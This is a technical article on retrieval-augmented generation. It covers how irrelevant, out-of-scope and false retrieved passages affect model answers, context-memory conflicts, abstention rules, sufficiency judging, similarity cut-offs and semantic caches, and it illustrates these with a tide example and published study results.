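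Missing labels can make a better system score lower, because a chunk that nobody has judged counts as irrelevant, even if it is a good text that earlier systems missed. In *Rank1* (2025), people judged the unlabelled passages that several rerankers had put in their top ten on an older test set. For one of the new models, 86.8% of these passages were relevant. Before comparing two systems, an operator should have somebody judge the top results of both.

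Keyword search alone is a sensible start if users type the exact names, codes or phrases that the texts contain. Vector search is better when they describe a problem in their own words, as people asking for an explanation often do. Using both is worthwhile if the fused list has a higher recall@100 on the test questions than either list alone.

A reranker can help if recall@100 is high but recall@5 is low, because the right chunks are being retrieved but ranked too low. If recall@100 is low, a reranker can't help, and the effort should go into the chunks, the embedding model or the wording of the search.

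An agent suits questions that need several texts, or search terms that become clear only after some reading. It takes more time and computation, and it produces no single ranked list to score. An operator can instead check whether the agent read the relevant chunks, which is recall without a fixed k. The operator can also record how many tokens the agent read to find them. Because an agent may search differently each time, the operator should run every question several times, in the program users will have.

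## How retrieval errors change the answer

Recall@k and nDCG usually score all irrelevant chunks alike, but the answer depends heavily on which irrelevant chunk the model receives. Suppose somebody asks why Pensacola usually gets only one high tide a day, and the retriever misses E2. The model may then receive one of four kinds of text.

| What reaches the model | Tide example | What may go wrong |
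|---|---|---|
| Nothing relevant | An article about refunds from the same help centre | The model declines, or answers from its weights without a source |
| A related but unhelpful passage | E3, on larger tides at new and full moon | The model blames the Sun's pull for the missing high tide |
| A true passage with the wrong scope | E1, on most coasts, or a note that Key West usually gets two high tides a day | The model applies the passage to Pensacola |
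| A false passage | A note that Pensacola usually gets two high tides a day | The model repeats the error and cites it |

E1 is true of most coasts, but not of Pensacola. A model given only E1 may overlook the word "most" and tell the reader that Pensacola gets two high tides a day, citing an accurate source. This reader would notice the error because the question already says there is one, but someone who had asked how many high tides Pensacola gets would not.

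### Passages without the answer

A model that receives only irrelevant text could ignore it and use what it learned in training, but its instructions may prevent that. In *In RAG We Trust?* (2026), the prompt told the model to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. It scored about six points higher with no context than with ordinary retrieval. When the search missed the relevant text, the model declined to name the team Colin Kaepernick played for, though it could do so without any passages.

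Training can also make a model rely too much on the documents it is given. Yandex's *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a model whose synthetic long training texts contained only questions that the supplied documents answered. Adding related documents that lacked the answer to factual test questions cut the model's score by 30% to 40%. Including irrelevant documents in some training examples reduced the drop to 10%, so the model had learned much of this distraction in training. The test prompts may have encouraged reliance on the documents, because each included four worked examples whose answers were in their documents.

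Small models can lose more than they gain from retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) separated the questions that a model could already answer from those it couldn't. On the known questions, a model with 7 billion parameters lost 51.2 points when it received ordinary search results, and 41.6 points even when it received ideal ones. On the unknown questions, ordinary results gained it 8.0 points. It knew only 18.5% of the answers, but the net effect was still negative:

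0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 = −3.0 points

Ideal retrieval raised the score by a net 4.2 points. The score counts only exact matches, so some of the answers counted as lost may have been correct but worded differently.

A small share of confusing passages can cause much of the loss in accuracy. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) filled inputs of 128,000 tokens with a mixture of easy distractors and hard ones, which are difficult to tell from relevant text. Accuracy on one question set was 91.5% with no hard distractors, 84.5% when they made up a tenth of the mixture, and 77.5% when they made up all of it, so half of the loss came from the first tenth. In inputs of 4,000 tokens, the whole loss was only five points. However, *MUDDLE* (2026) cites earlier work in which some off-topic documents improved the answers.

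### True passages about the wrong thing

An out-of-scope passage is harder to catch than a false one, because checking whether it is true will not reveal the problem. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MISLEADQA*, compared the two kinds directly. Their dataset has 959 multiple-choice questions, each with three short passages. For the question "How many high tides a day does Pensacola usually get?", the passages would be:

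- correct: Pensacola usually gets one;
- out of scope: Key West usually gets two;
- false: Pensacola usually gets two.

The out-of-scope and false passages suggest the same wrong answer, called the lure. The false passage is the correct one with only the answer swapped, so differences in style can't explain the results. The real questions cover minimum wages in US states (400), other facts that depend on a date or place (367), and people or things that share a name (192). The options include the correct answer, the lure, two other wrong answers and "Insufficient information".

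Wang and colleagues tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage, which left between 388 and 512 per model. The table shows averages across the six models and, in the rows with two passages, across both passage orders.

| Passages in the input | Correct answer | Lure |
|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | 56.8% | 29.3% |
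| False only | 18.0% | 75.4% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | 98.8% | 0.9% |
| False and correct | 77.1% | 21.0% |

Adding the correct passage almost eliminated the effect of the out-of-scope one. These two passages do not conflict, since Pensacola can have one high tide and Key West two, and the model only has to pick the passage that matches the question. The false passage contradicts the correct one, and nothing in either text shows which is right.

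Models chose the lure 3.9% of the time when the correct passage came before the false one, and 38.1% of the time when the order was reversed. Many systems insert chunks in rank order, so a false chunk that ranks first could do much more harm than one that ranks second. The passages followed the question in this test, so the effect could come from a passage being first or from its being nearest the question.

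The lure rates varied widely between models and question sets. OLMo 2 chose the lure for 72.8% of questions with an out-of-scope passage, while the other five models averaged 20.6%. The rate was 7.6% for one set of questions about places and 73.6% for questions about namesakes, though the wording of the sets may explain part of the gap. Some of the "known" answers were lucky guesses. Wang and colleagues reordered the options for a sample of 200 questions and kept only the questions that a model answered correctly in all three orders, which lowered the lure rates to 17.6% for out-of-scope passages and 57.9% for false ones.

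One possible cause is that models do not recognise the mismatch. In a separate request about the same 200 questions, the models judged whether each passage applied to the question. They identified only 62.4% of the out-of-scope passages as not applicable, although every passage named its date, place or subject. Models chose the lure for 66.1% of questions when they had judged the out-of-scope passage applicable, and still chose it for 20.3% when they had correctly rejected the passage.

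Wang and colleagues also instructed the models to answer only from applicable passages, without outside knowledge, and to decline if no passage applied or if passages conflicted. The table shows how often the models complied.

| Passages in the input | Required response | Before | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | Decline | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False only | The false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
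| Correct only | Correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | Correct answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| False and correct | Decline | 1.7% | 44.5% |

With only an out-of-scope passage, the instruction roughly halved the lure rate, from 29.3% to 15.1%. It also cut correct answers from 56.8% to 7.0%, because the models declined questions they could have answered. Losing about 50 correct answers per 100 questions to avoid 14 wrong ones may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for trivia. The instruction also lowered accuracy when the correct passage was present, and it does not protect against a false passage on the right subject, since it tells the model to repeat what the passage says.

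These models are small by current standards, and Wang and colleagues turned off step-by-step reasoning in those that had it. Larger or reasoning models may do better. But real passages often leave their scope unstated, which should make a mismatch harder to spot. E2, for example, mentions only "the Gulf".

False text also misleads larger models. Havaldar and Santus's *When RAG Fails to Equalize* (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, questions covering 2,135 listed companies. Each false passage put one company's name into another's Wikipedia summary. For example, Johnson & Johnson's summary was changed to describe Apple as a pharmaceutical company based in New Jersey. The distracting passage was the same summary with Johnson & Johnson's name left in place. False passages generally did more harm than distracting ones, though larger models resisted them better. *RAGStress*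 (2026) deliberately corrupted the store that five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, retrieved from. The main effects on accuracy ranged from 10 to 71 points.

### How irrelevant text interferes inside a model

The reason an irrelevant passage affects a model's answer is less obvious than the reason a false one does. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for the cause inside five open models. They put different sentences before "The capital of Germany is" and measured the change in the logit of "Berlin". A logit is the raw score a model gives each possible next token before converting the scores into probabilities.

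| Sentence placed first | Change in Berlin's score |
|---|---|
| Germany's capital city is Berlin. | +4.8 |
| The capital of France is Paris. | +1.8 |
| Computers are useful. | −1.1 |
| Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently. | −2.3 |
| The capital of Germany is Munich. | −2.6 |

A drop of 2.3 in the score of "Berlin" would divide its odds by about ten if the other scores stayed the same. The longer sentence about computers did almost as much harm as the false statement. The sentence about France helped, probably because it showed what sort of answer the prompt called for. Out-of-scope passages could still do harm, because this one may also have raised the score of "Paris".

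The interference involves attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to the position where the model predicts the next one. Each head divides a fixed amount of attention among those tokens. Kukreja and colleagues traced what happened when they added an irrelevant sentence.

1. The information that the model attaches to "Germany" stayed intact, and the model also built up associations for "Computers".
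2. Some heads copied the irrelevant words to the final position, whether or not they had anything to do with the question. The heads that look for an answer mostly ignored them.
3. A small group, which Kukreja and colleagues call intrusion heads, moved part of its attention from the question to the irrelevant sentence. These heads then favoured words related to computers. The support they gave "Berlin" fell mainly because they carried less from the question itself, and not because the sentence about computers argued against Berlin.

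The remedy they tested blocks the intrusion heads from attending to the inserted text. Let P be the part of a head's output that comes from the inserted text, U the part that comes from everything else, and a the share of attention that the inserted text received. Then:

output before = P + U

output after = U / (1 − a)

If a = 0.4, blocking removes P and makes the question's contribution two thirds larger. There is no need to run the model a second time without the irrelevant text.

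Kukreja and colleagues used simple factual prompts to choose about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total. They blocked the same heads on four other tasks: two sets of arithmetic problems, questions that combine two Wikipedia passages, and questions about medical abstracts. This recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distracting text (range 49% to 63%). Blocking 20 heads recovered only 31%, because some of the extra heads also attend to useful text. Replacing the model's whole internal state at the final position with the state from a clean run recovered 98%. This method is impractical because it requires the input without the distraction, but the result suggests that most of the harm is reversible.

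The four models tested have about 7 billion parameters each, and none has been trained to follow instructions as a chat assistant is. The method needs access to the model's internals, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give their customers. The software must be told which part of the input to block, and it can't detect whether that part is relevant. With the chosen heads, the method kept most of the benefit of a correct passage, but heads may not always behave so consistently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads that favoured the inserted text and heads that favoured the model's memory switched roles after a slight change in the conflict.

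### Better retrieval without better answers

Mathur, Rittner and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers*, tested whether a better retriever leads to better answers. They used 947 laws, standards and other documents about AI policy, split into 7,893 chunks. They tuned a ColBERT retriever on policy questions and, separately, used people's preferences between pairs of answers to tune the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that wrote the answers.

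On 50 questions with labelled passages, the best tuned retriever raised the mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the position of the first relevant chunk) from 0.64 to 0.75 and recall@5 from 0.22 to 0.29. Answer accuracy, measured on 300 other questions drawn from expert commentary, did not improve accordingly.

| Retriever | Model writing the answer | Answer accuracy |
|---|---|---|
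| None | Mistral | 0.581 |
| Standard | Mistral | 0.605 |
| Tuned | Mistral | 0.580 |
| Standard | Tuned Mistral | 0.601 |
| Tuned | Tuned Mistral | 0.559 |
| None | GPT-5.4 | 0.777 |

With 300 questions, a gap of two or three points could easily be chance, so the table does not prove that tuning the retriever made answers worse. The higher ranking scores suggested that answers would improve, but the table shows no sign of this. Ranking also did not improve on every measure, since tuning lowered recall@20 from 0.59 to 0.48.

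The errors Mathur and colleagues describe suggest a reason. Some questions concerned recent policies that were missing from the store, so the retriever returned related but outdated documents, and the model answered from them confidently. The retriever also returned passages from the wrong country, because governments borrow one another's wording, and the model attributed one country's rules to another. Tuning makes a retriever better at finding the closest match in the store, which helps only if the store contains the answer. If E2 were missing from the tide store, a weak retriever might return E4 and a strong one a note about Key West, and the Key West note is more likely to mislead.

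The model that writes the answer can also limit accuracy. BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022), in *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, used 340 questions that require combining several statements. The retriever missed at least one needed statement in nearly 85% of cases, and a small Flan-T5 model got 19% of those questions right. When the retriever found every needed statement, the model still got only 34% right. Today's models combine statements far better, but giving a model the right passages by hand and counting the remaining errors is still a useful test for any system.

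### When the text contradicts what the model learned

Some errors come from a conflict between a retrieved text and the knowledge in the model's weights. For example, a page may list two high tides a day for Pensacola when the model learned that there is one. Researchers disagree about whether the model should follow the text or weigh how reliable the text is.

The main argument for following the text is that people can check and correct a text much more easily than a model's memory, which is also the reason for keeping a store. If someone asks what a contract requires, the model's opinion about what contracts usually require is irrelevant.

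Several methods make a model more likely to follow the context it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a training method that rewards a model when a judge decides that the context supports its answer, whether or not the answer seems true. Adding this reward to ordinary training for correct answers improved the model's score on a test where the contexts are deliberately false and the right response is to follow them. The model had not trained on any examples from that test. Its average accuracy on other tests was slightly lower than with ordinary training alone.

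Other methods leave the weights unchanged and adjust the probabilities as the model writes. AdaCAD compares the model's next-word probabilities with and without the retrieved text, and pushes the answer towards the text more strongly the more they differ. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) objects that a large difference reveals a conflict but not which side is wrong, so the push is strongest where the text is wrong. The paper gives the example of a system that answered from a forum joke and a satirical article, although the model had the right answer in memory. It is equally critical of methods that favour the model's memory, because they lose what a correct text adds.

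On this view, a system should judge each case, as models already do to some extent. According to *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), earlier studies found that models accept coherent evidence against their beliefs but resist mixed evidence, especially about well-known facts. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) adds that a source's stated authority affects which side a model takes. Stated authority is a weak safeguard for an open store, since any text can claim it.

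Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, let the user's instruction decide. In strict mode, the user asks for an answer based strictly on the text. In truth mode, the user asks for the true answer and warns that the text may be wrong. Their method, Intent-Guided Decoding, computes three probabilities for each possible next token: one from the ordinary prompt, one from a prompt that insists on the text, and one from prompts without the text. It combines them as follows:

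p(final) ∝ p(ordinary) × [p(text) / p(memory)]^λ

λ is positive when the method favours the text and negative when it favours the memory. If the text and the memory agree, λ is close to zero and little changes. If they disagree, its sign depends on the mode and on whether the model is more confident in its answer from the text or from memory. Strict mode starts with 90% trust in the text and truth mode with 30%. Before any of this, a filter replaces the answer with the one from memory if the model strongly prefers that answer when working from memory and does not prefer the text's answer under the ordinary prompt.

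Suppose a false note gives Pensacola two high tides, and the ordinary prompt gives "two" a probability of 0.7 and "one" 0.3. The text prompt gives them 0.9 and 0.1, and the memory prompts 0.2 and 0.8. With λ = −0.5, "one" rises to 0.72. With λ = 0.5, "two" rises to 0.93. (These numbers are invented.)

The results for Qwen2.5-14B in truth mode show both the benefit and the drawback. The first three question sets pair each question with a false text, while SQuAD pairs each question with the correct paragraph and some distracting ones.

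| Question set | No text | Text and a sceptical prompt | Intent-Guided Decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 91.5% | 42.0% | 77.0% |
| CounterFact | 92.8% | 36.0% | 89.4% |
| ConflictBank | 61.2% | 12.0% | 55.4% |
| SQuAD | 31.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% |

Even when the model was warned that the text might be wrong, false text more than halved its accuracy on all three sets. Intent-Guided Decoding recovered most of that accuracy but lost 6.4 points on SQuAD, where the text was right. Across the five models that Jin and colleagues tested, it cut the share of answers copied from false text from 57.9% to 22.5%. In strict mode, it instead made Qwen2.5-14B follow the text more often, on 81% of the NQ-Swap questions rather than 63%.

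The truth-mode tests favour the method because in all three conflict sets the text is wrong and the model's memory is often right, so trusting memory improves the answers. If the text reported a new prime minister and the model confidently remembered the old one, the same setting would push the answer towards the outdated name.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *ERA*, tried to teach a language model when to trust each source. They sorted training questions by whether the model already knew the answer and whether the retrieved passages contained it.

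| | Passages contain the answer | Passages do not |
|---|---|---|
| Model knows the answer | Answer | Answer from memory |
| Model doesn't know | Answer from the passages | Say "I don't know" |

The training compares a preferred response with a rejected one for each question. When neither the model nor the passages hold the answer, even a lucky correct guess counts as rejected. Two added components estimate which of the four cases applies, one with the passages and one without them. Examples on which these estimates clash get more weight in training:

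weight = 1 + γ × conflict × (1 − uncertainty about the passages)

The constant γ sets how much the conflict counts. When the passages are unclear, the last factor is close to zero, so the model learns little from a conflict with unreliable text.

ERA's overall score, which balances correct answers against correct refusals, was 0.545 on Qwen3-8B and 0.604 on Llama 3.1 8B. An earlier method that trains on the same four cases without the conflict weighting scored 0.465 and 0.524. After ERA training, the Qwen model still answered just 45% of questions correctly when only the passages contained the answer, and the Llama model 37%.

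### Which situations favour which

The published results are hard to compare because each test rewards one behaviour. A model can do well by always accepting the supplied text if the test rewards following it, or by always rejecting the text if it is always false. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes asking the same question with a verified update, a plausible false update, insufficient evidence, or an instruction to answer according to a fictional document. The test would report how often the model switches its answer when it should and how often it switches without justification. The dates and origins of the sources would vary while the candidate answers stayed the same.

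Until such tests exist, the best policy depends on the store and the question. Following the text makes sense when the user asks about a particular document, when the facts are private or change often, and when editors review what enters the store. It suits the tide store because editors review the entries, but it makes those editors responsible for every error. Weighing the text makes more sense when the system searches the open web, where anyone can publish a page, and when the question is about stable, well-known facts that the model probably learned correctly.

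Retrieval is most useful on subjects a model knows little about, but those are also the subjects on which it is least able to judge whether the retrieved text is true. A model can't recognise a false statement about a small company it knows nothing about. In Havaldar and Santus's test, false text had less effect in some of the markets that models already knew well, though not consistently. Low confidence is not a dependable warning either, since Elbadry and colleagues found that standard confidence measures were barely better than chance at identifying outdated facts.

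The system can use the recorded scope, date and approver of each text to settle some conflicts before passing the texts to the model. If a reviewed text still conflicts with the model's memory, the model can answer from the text and mention the disagreement. If two reviewed texts conflict, the model can give both answers with their dates, so that the reader and the editor learn that one of the texts needs correcting.

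## Choosing what to insert and when to decline to answer

A model can report a conflict between two reviewed texts only if the system has put both in its input. Inserting more chunks makes that more likely, but it also lengthens the input and adds more passages that can mislead the model. The designer has to choose how many chunks to insert and in what order. For each question, the system has to judge whether those chunks are enough for an answer, and decline if they are not.

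### What length costs

A longer input can make answers worse even when the model finds the right passage in it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split short problems into evidence and a question and put up to 30,000 tokens of unrelated essays between them. In a separate request, they asked the models to recite the evidence word for word. Llama 3.1 8B did so perfectly for 970 of 1,000 exam-style questions, but its accuracy on the same 1,000 questions fell by 24.2%.

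Distraction explains only part of the loss. Performance also dropped when the filler was blank space, and even when the model could not attend to the filler, so only the distance between the evidence and the question had changed. Losses ranged from 13.9% to 85% across the experiments.

Larger closed models of the time gave mixed results. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school maths problems and 1 point on the exam-style questions, while Gemini gained 6 points on the maths. Claude 3.5 fell by 67.6 points on the exam-style questions, to 14.6%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so Claude probably often failed to choose an option.

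Real inputs contain many other documents. In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) tested 35 open-weight models on documents that software had generated from a database of invented facts, so the correct answers were known for certain. Some were trap questions about things that appear nowhere in the documents, and the fabrication rate is the share of these to which a model gave a made-up answer. A dash marks a length at which Roig did not run the model.

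| Model | Accuracy at 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 | Fabrication at 32,000 tokens | 128,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.4% | 87.4% | – | 1.19% | 3.19% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9% | 87.9% | 82.7% | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3% | 85.8% | 37.7% | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6% | 38.4% | – | 41.7% | 53.9% | – |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of made-up answers in the study, at 1.19%, while the median model made up an answer to about a quarter of the trap questions at 32,000 tokens. These rates are best cases, because Roig reports each model at the randomness setting where it did best. Among the 26 models that Roig ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 points at the longer length. The losses ranged from 3.2 to 28.3 points, except for one very small model that gained 3.8 points on a very low score.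 The longer inputs also contained more documents to compare, so the losses combine the effects of length and distraction.

None of the 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens kept its fabrication rate below 10%, but those 11 included only one of the five models that had stayed below 10% at 128,000 tokens. The study also covers no closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the closed models in Du and colleagues' test date from 2024. Open models differ from one another so much that neither study is a good guide to the current closed ones.

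These results are a reason to run tests before relying on Anthropic's advice to put a whole store of up to 200,000 tokens in the prompt. GLM 4.6 looked safe at 128,000 tokens but made up most of its answers to trap questions at 200,000.

### How many chunks, and in what order

Retrieving more chunks can also make a model more confident in wrong answers, as Nguyen, Dang and colleagues (2026) found in *URAG*. They turned open questions from five fields into multiple-choice ones and measured how many options a system had to keep to be reasonably certain of including the right one, with fewer options meaning higher confidence. Higher accuracy often came with higher confidence, but this link broke down when the retrieved text was irrelevant.

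No single k suits every question in the tide store. The Pensacola question needs only E2, and a second chunk would probably be the misleading E1. The question about a second high tide flooding a road during a storm needs both E1 and E4, so k = 1 fails. An operator who has to use a single k can try several values on the test questions, such as 3, 5, 10 and 20, and keep the smallest one after which the answers stop improving.

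Du and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had trouble with evidence near the middle of a long input, which favours putting the best chunk first or last. But when they placed the evidence directly before the question, accuracy dropped by a similar amount, so good ordering does not remove the need for a shorter input. Putting a chunk first is also risky if the chunk is false, since the models in MISLEADQA chose the false answer about ten times as often when the false passage preceded the correct one. Chunks from the same text should keep their original order. For example, the "there" in E2's second sentence makes sense only after the first.

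Du and colleagues also had GPT-4o copy out the evidence it found and then put the copy directly before the question in a new, shorter prompt. This raised its score on a long-input test by up to 4%. A RAG system can do the same when it has to insert a lot of text, but this takes an extra request.

### Judging whether the passages are enough

Suppose the retriever returns E1 and E3 for the Pensacola question. Both are about tides, but together they don't contain enough to explain Pensacola's single high tide. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call a context sufficient if its information allows a plausible answer to the question. "Plausible" means the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about a birthplace. The answer need not be true, because a running system has to judge sufficiency before anyone knows the true answer. A false note that Pensacola usually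 gets two high tides a day is therefore sufficient context for the question of how many it gets.

Under this definition, a text is not sufficient if it leaves out a link needed to reach the answer. For example, a text that gives the birthplace of Bob's mother is not sufficient for a question about Bob's own birthplace. E2 alone is also insufficient because it omits the fact that Pensacola is on the northern Gulf coast. A model that has learned this can still answer correctly. An editor can fix the omission by adding the town's name to E2.

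Joren and colleagues used a prompt to automate the judgement of whether the passages are sufficient to answer the question. Gemini 1.5 Pro received the question and the passages and first listed the smaller questions it would have to settle, including any assumptions hidden in the main question and any arithmetic. It answered those, then returned 1 for sufficient or 0 for insufficient. On 115 deliberately hard cases, it agreed with human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 87% without it. Checking whether the passages contain the known right answer matched the human labels 81% of the time, but this method can't be used in a running system, where the right answer isn't known.

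The passages were insufficient in 52 of the 115 cases. Here is how five models of 2024 responded to those cases.

| Model | Declined | Answered wrongly | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 73.1% | 19.2% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 61.5% | 15.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.8% | 36.5% | 9.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.0% | 40.4% | 9.6% |

Each case changes a model's score by almost two points, so small differences between models mean little. The same models also answered 3% to 25% of the questions wrongly when the passages were sufficient.

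Retrieval made models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84.1% of the questions when it had no passages and 52% when it had them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's share fell from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this drop is intended, since many passages did contain the answer, but the table shows that the models also answered when they shouldn't have.

Declining every time the rater returns 0 would withhold many correct answers. On three standard question sets, the stronger models answered 35% to 62% of the questions correctly despite insufficient passages. Some of these were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and in others the model supplied the missing link from memory, as it would with E2. Joren and colleagues therefore used a simple classifier to predict errors from both the rater's label and the model's own estimate that its answer was right. The share of correct answers among those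 given rose by 2% to 10% compared with using the model's estimate alone, except in one case, a weak model on hard questions, where adding the label didn't help.

They also tried to train models to decline by replacing a fifth of the training answers with "I don't know". On a set of questions that combine several facts, the small Mistral model declined 11.8% of the time before this training and 1% to 2% afterwards.

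### Judging the passages together

Joren and colleagues also used a cheaper rater that read 1,600 tokens at a time. The software split the passages into pieces and labeled the whole context sufficient if any one piece was. That rule fails when an answer depends on two texts, as the one about the flooded road does, since neither E1 nor E4 is enough alone.

*SURE-RAG* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) judges the set of passages as a whole. A small model reads a candidate answer with each passage in turn and estimates the probabilities that the passage supports the answer, refutes it or does neither. The two obvious ways of combining these estimates both fail. Taking the highest support score lets one supporting passage make up for the absence of another that the answer needs. Averaging hides refutations. In an invented example, if one passage refutes the answer with probability 0.9 and three others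 with probability 0.05 each, the average is only 0.26.

SURE-RAG instead computes several summaries of the estimates: how many of the answer's claims have support, the strongest support and the strongest refutation, how far the passages disagree, and how uncertain the retriever was. A simple classifier turns these into one of three labels: supported, refuted or insufficient. The system then calculates

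score = P(supported) − β × uncertainty

where β sets how heavily uncertainty counts. It answers only if the label is "supported" and the score reaches a threshold.

Qiu and colleagues measured how well each method assigned the three labels, on a scale from 0 to 1, using 4,026 cases built from two-step questions. SURE-RAG scored 0.895, and a model that read all the passages at once scored 0.889. Averaging scored 0.652, and GPT-4o, judging a sample of the cases, scored 0.728. Removing the summaries for disagreement, conflict or coverage one at a time hardly changed SURE-RAG's score. Removing the retriever's uncertainty lowered it to 0.837, but that signal came partly from how the researchers built the cases. The test therefore supports judging passages together, but it is weak evidence for this particular set of summaries. On HaluBench, a collection of more natural answers, SURE-RAG was much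 worse than GPT-4o at spotting bad ones (0.334 against 0.739).

### Sufficient but wrong

A false passage can pass any test of sufficiency. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters the same questions with different sets of five passages. In the misleading sets, software had replaced the right answer in one passage with a wrong one, for example changing the name of the singer Tami Lynn to Anne Archer. The other four passages did not contain the answer. Setiawan compared three prompts and two checks that use the answer the model gives without any passages.

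| Method | Answered despite the misleading passage | Answered when all passages were good | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without a rule about declining | 58.2% | 91.7% | 0.2% |
| Prompt to decline if the passages are not enough | 41.6% | 79.3% | 0% (baseline) |
| Prompt to reason about this first | 37.8% | 78.5% | 5.3% |
| Decline if the model's own answer differs | 13.3% | 33.4% | 49.8% |
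| Decline if a passage contradicts the model's own answer | 14.0% | 54.7% | 31.0% |

The last column gives the share of questions that a model declined under each method, counting only those it answered correctly from good passages under the plain rule to decline.

The plain rule worked when the answer was simply missing, with the models answering at most 1% of the questions. When the passage was misleading, they answered 13.6% to 74.3%, depending on the model and question set. Across all five methods, 59.6% of the answers to misleading passages repeated the planted name, 36.2% were wrong in another way, and 4.3% were correct. Under the plain rule alone, 63% repeated the planted name.

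It is debatable whether all of this counts as failure, since the models were told to answer only from the passages and no other passage contradicted the false one. Setiawan concludes that such prompts test whether the context is sufficient, not whether it is correct. The two checks do look for errors, but they rely on the model's memory, which was right for only 12% of these questions. Without passages, one of the models declined 95% of the questions in one set, so the checks had nothing to compare. Setiawan did not test larger models, which remember more. For small models, keeping false texts out of the store protects better than any instruction.

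### Coverage against error

Every rule for declining trades coverage, the share of questions that the system answers, against error, the share of its answers that are wrong:

coverage = questions answered / all questions

error = wrong answers / questions answered

Suppose a system scores each answer between 0 and 1 and shows only answers that reach a threshold. In this invented example, it would get 800 of 1,000 questions right if it showed every answer.

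| Threshold | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Coverage | Error | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 900 | 135 | 90% | 15% | 35 |
| 0.6 | 700 | 49 | 70% | 7% | 149 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 8 | 40% | 2% | 408 |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 prevents 86 wrong answers but withholds 114 more correct ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 1.3 times as much harm as a missing one. Raising it further to 0.8 prevents 41 more wrong answers but withholds another 259 correct ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is more than six times as harmful.

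The benefit of declining to answer depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In Qiu and colleagues' test, an error is an answer that the passages do not support. At 30% coverage, meaning that the system answered 30% of the cases, SURE-RAG's error rate was 16.4%, compared with 25.9% for averaging. At 50% coverage the rates were 36.0% and 37.8%, and at 70% SURE-RAG was slightly worse, at 54.6% against 53.5%. Most of the benchmark's conditions supply evidence that does not support the answer, so a system that answers 70% of the cases is bound to accept some unsupported ones. A figure for accuracy on answered cases therefore means little without the coverage.

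An operator should choose the threshold on one set of questions and measure the error on another. The measured error applies only while users' questions and the store stay similar.

### Why a fixed similarity cut-off is unreliable

Using cosine similarity as the score takes no extra computation, because the vector search has already calculated it. Many systems drop every chunk that scores below a fixed value, such as 0.75, and decline to answer if none is left. But cosine similarity is meant to rank the chunks for one question, not to compare scores across questions.

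Contrastive training does nothing to make a similarity of 0.75 mean the same for two questions, because the loss compares a question's right passage only with wrong passages for the same question. Adding 0.1 to all the similarities of that question would multiply every term in the fraction by the same factor, which cancels and leaves the loss unchanged.

In the tide example, E1 scores 0.80 for the Pensacola question and gives the wrong explanation. If someone asks only why the water was so high last night, the right text, E4, might score just 0.62 (another invented number). A cut-off of 0.75 would admit E1 and exclude E4. A cut-off also stops being valid when the operator changes the embedding model.

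### Returning an old answer to a new question

In ordinary retrieval, a model can still ignore an irrelevant chunk that passed the cut-off. A semantic cache removes that safeguard. It stores earlier questions with their answers, and when a new question is similar enough to an old one, it returns the old answer without running the model. This saves time and money, but two almost identical questions can need different answers. "Why does Galveston have only one high tide a day?" differs from the Pensacola question by one word, so the cache would probably return the Pensacola explanation, although Galveston has a mixed tide.

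Cui, Ma and Tang (2026), in *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent*, measured how often this happens. They replayed five streams of questions against error budgets of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, for 15 tests in total. An error budget is the largest share of all questions that may receive a wrong stored answer. Three fixed cut-offs gave these results.

| Cut-off | Reused on chat prompts | Reused on web searches | Reused on a mixed stream | Tests within budget | Wrong stored answers in the worst run |
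|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 65.6% | 23.2% | 0.3% | 9 of 15 | 5.2% of questions |
| 0.98 | 51.5% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 9 of 15 | 4.0% |
| 0.99 | 32.3% | 8.6% | 0.1% | 10 of 15 | 2.6% |

The same cut-off led to reused answers for two thirds of the questions in one stream and almost none in another. Even with a cut-off of 0.99, the worst run had five times as many errors as the strictest error limit allows.

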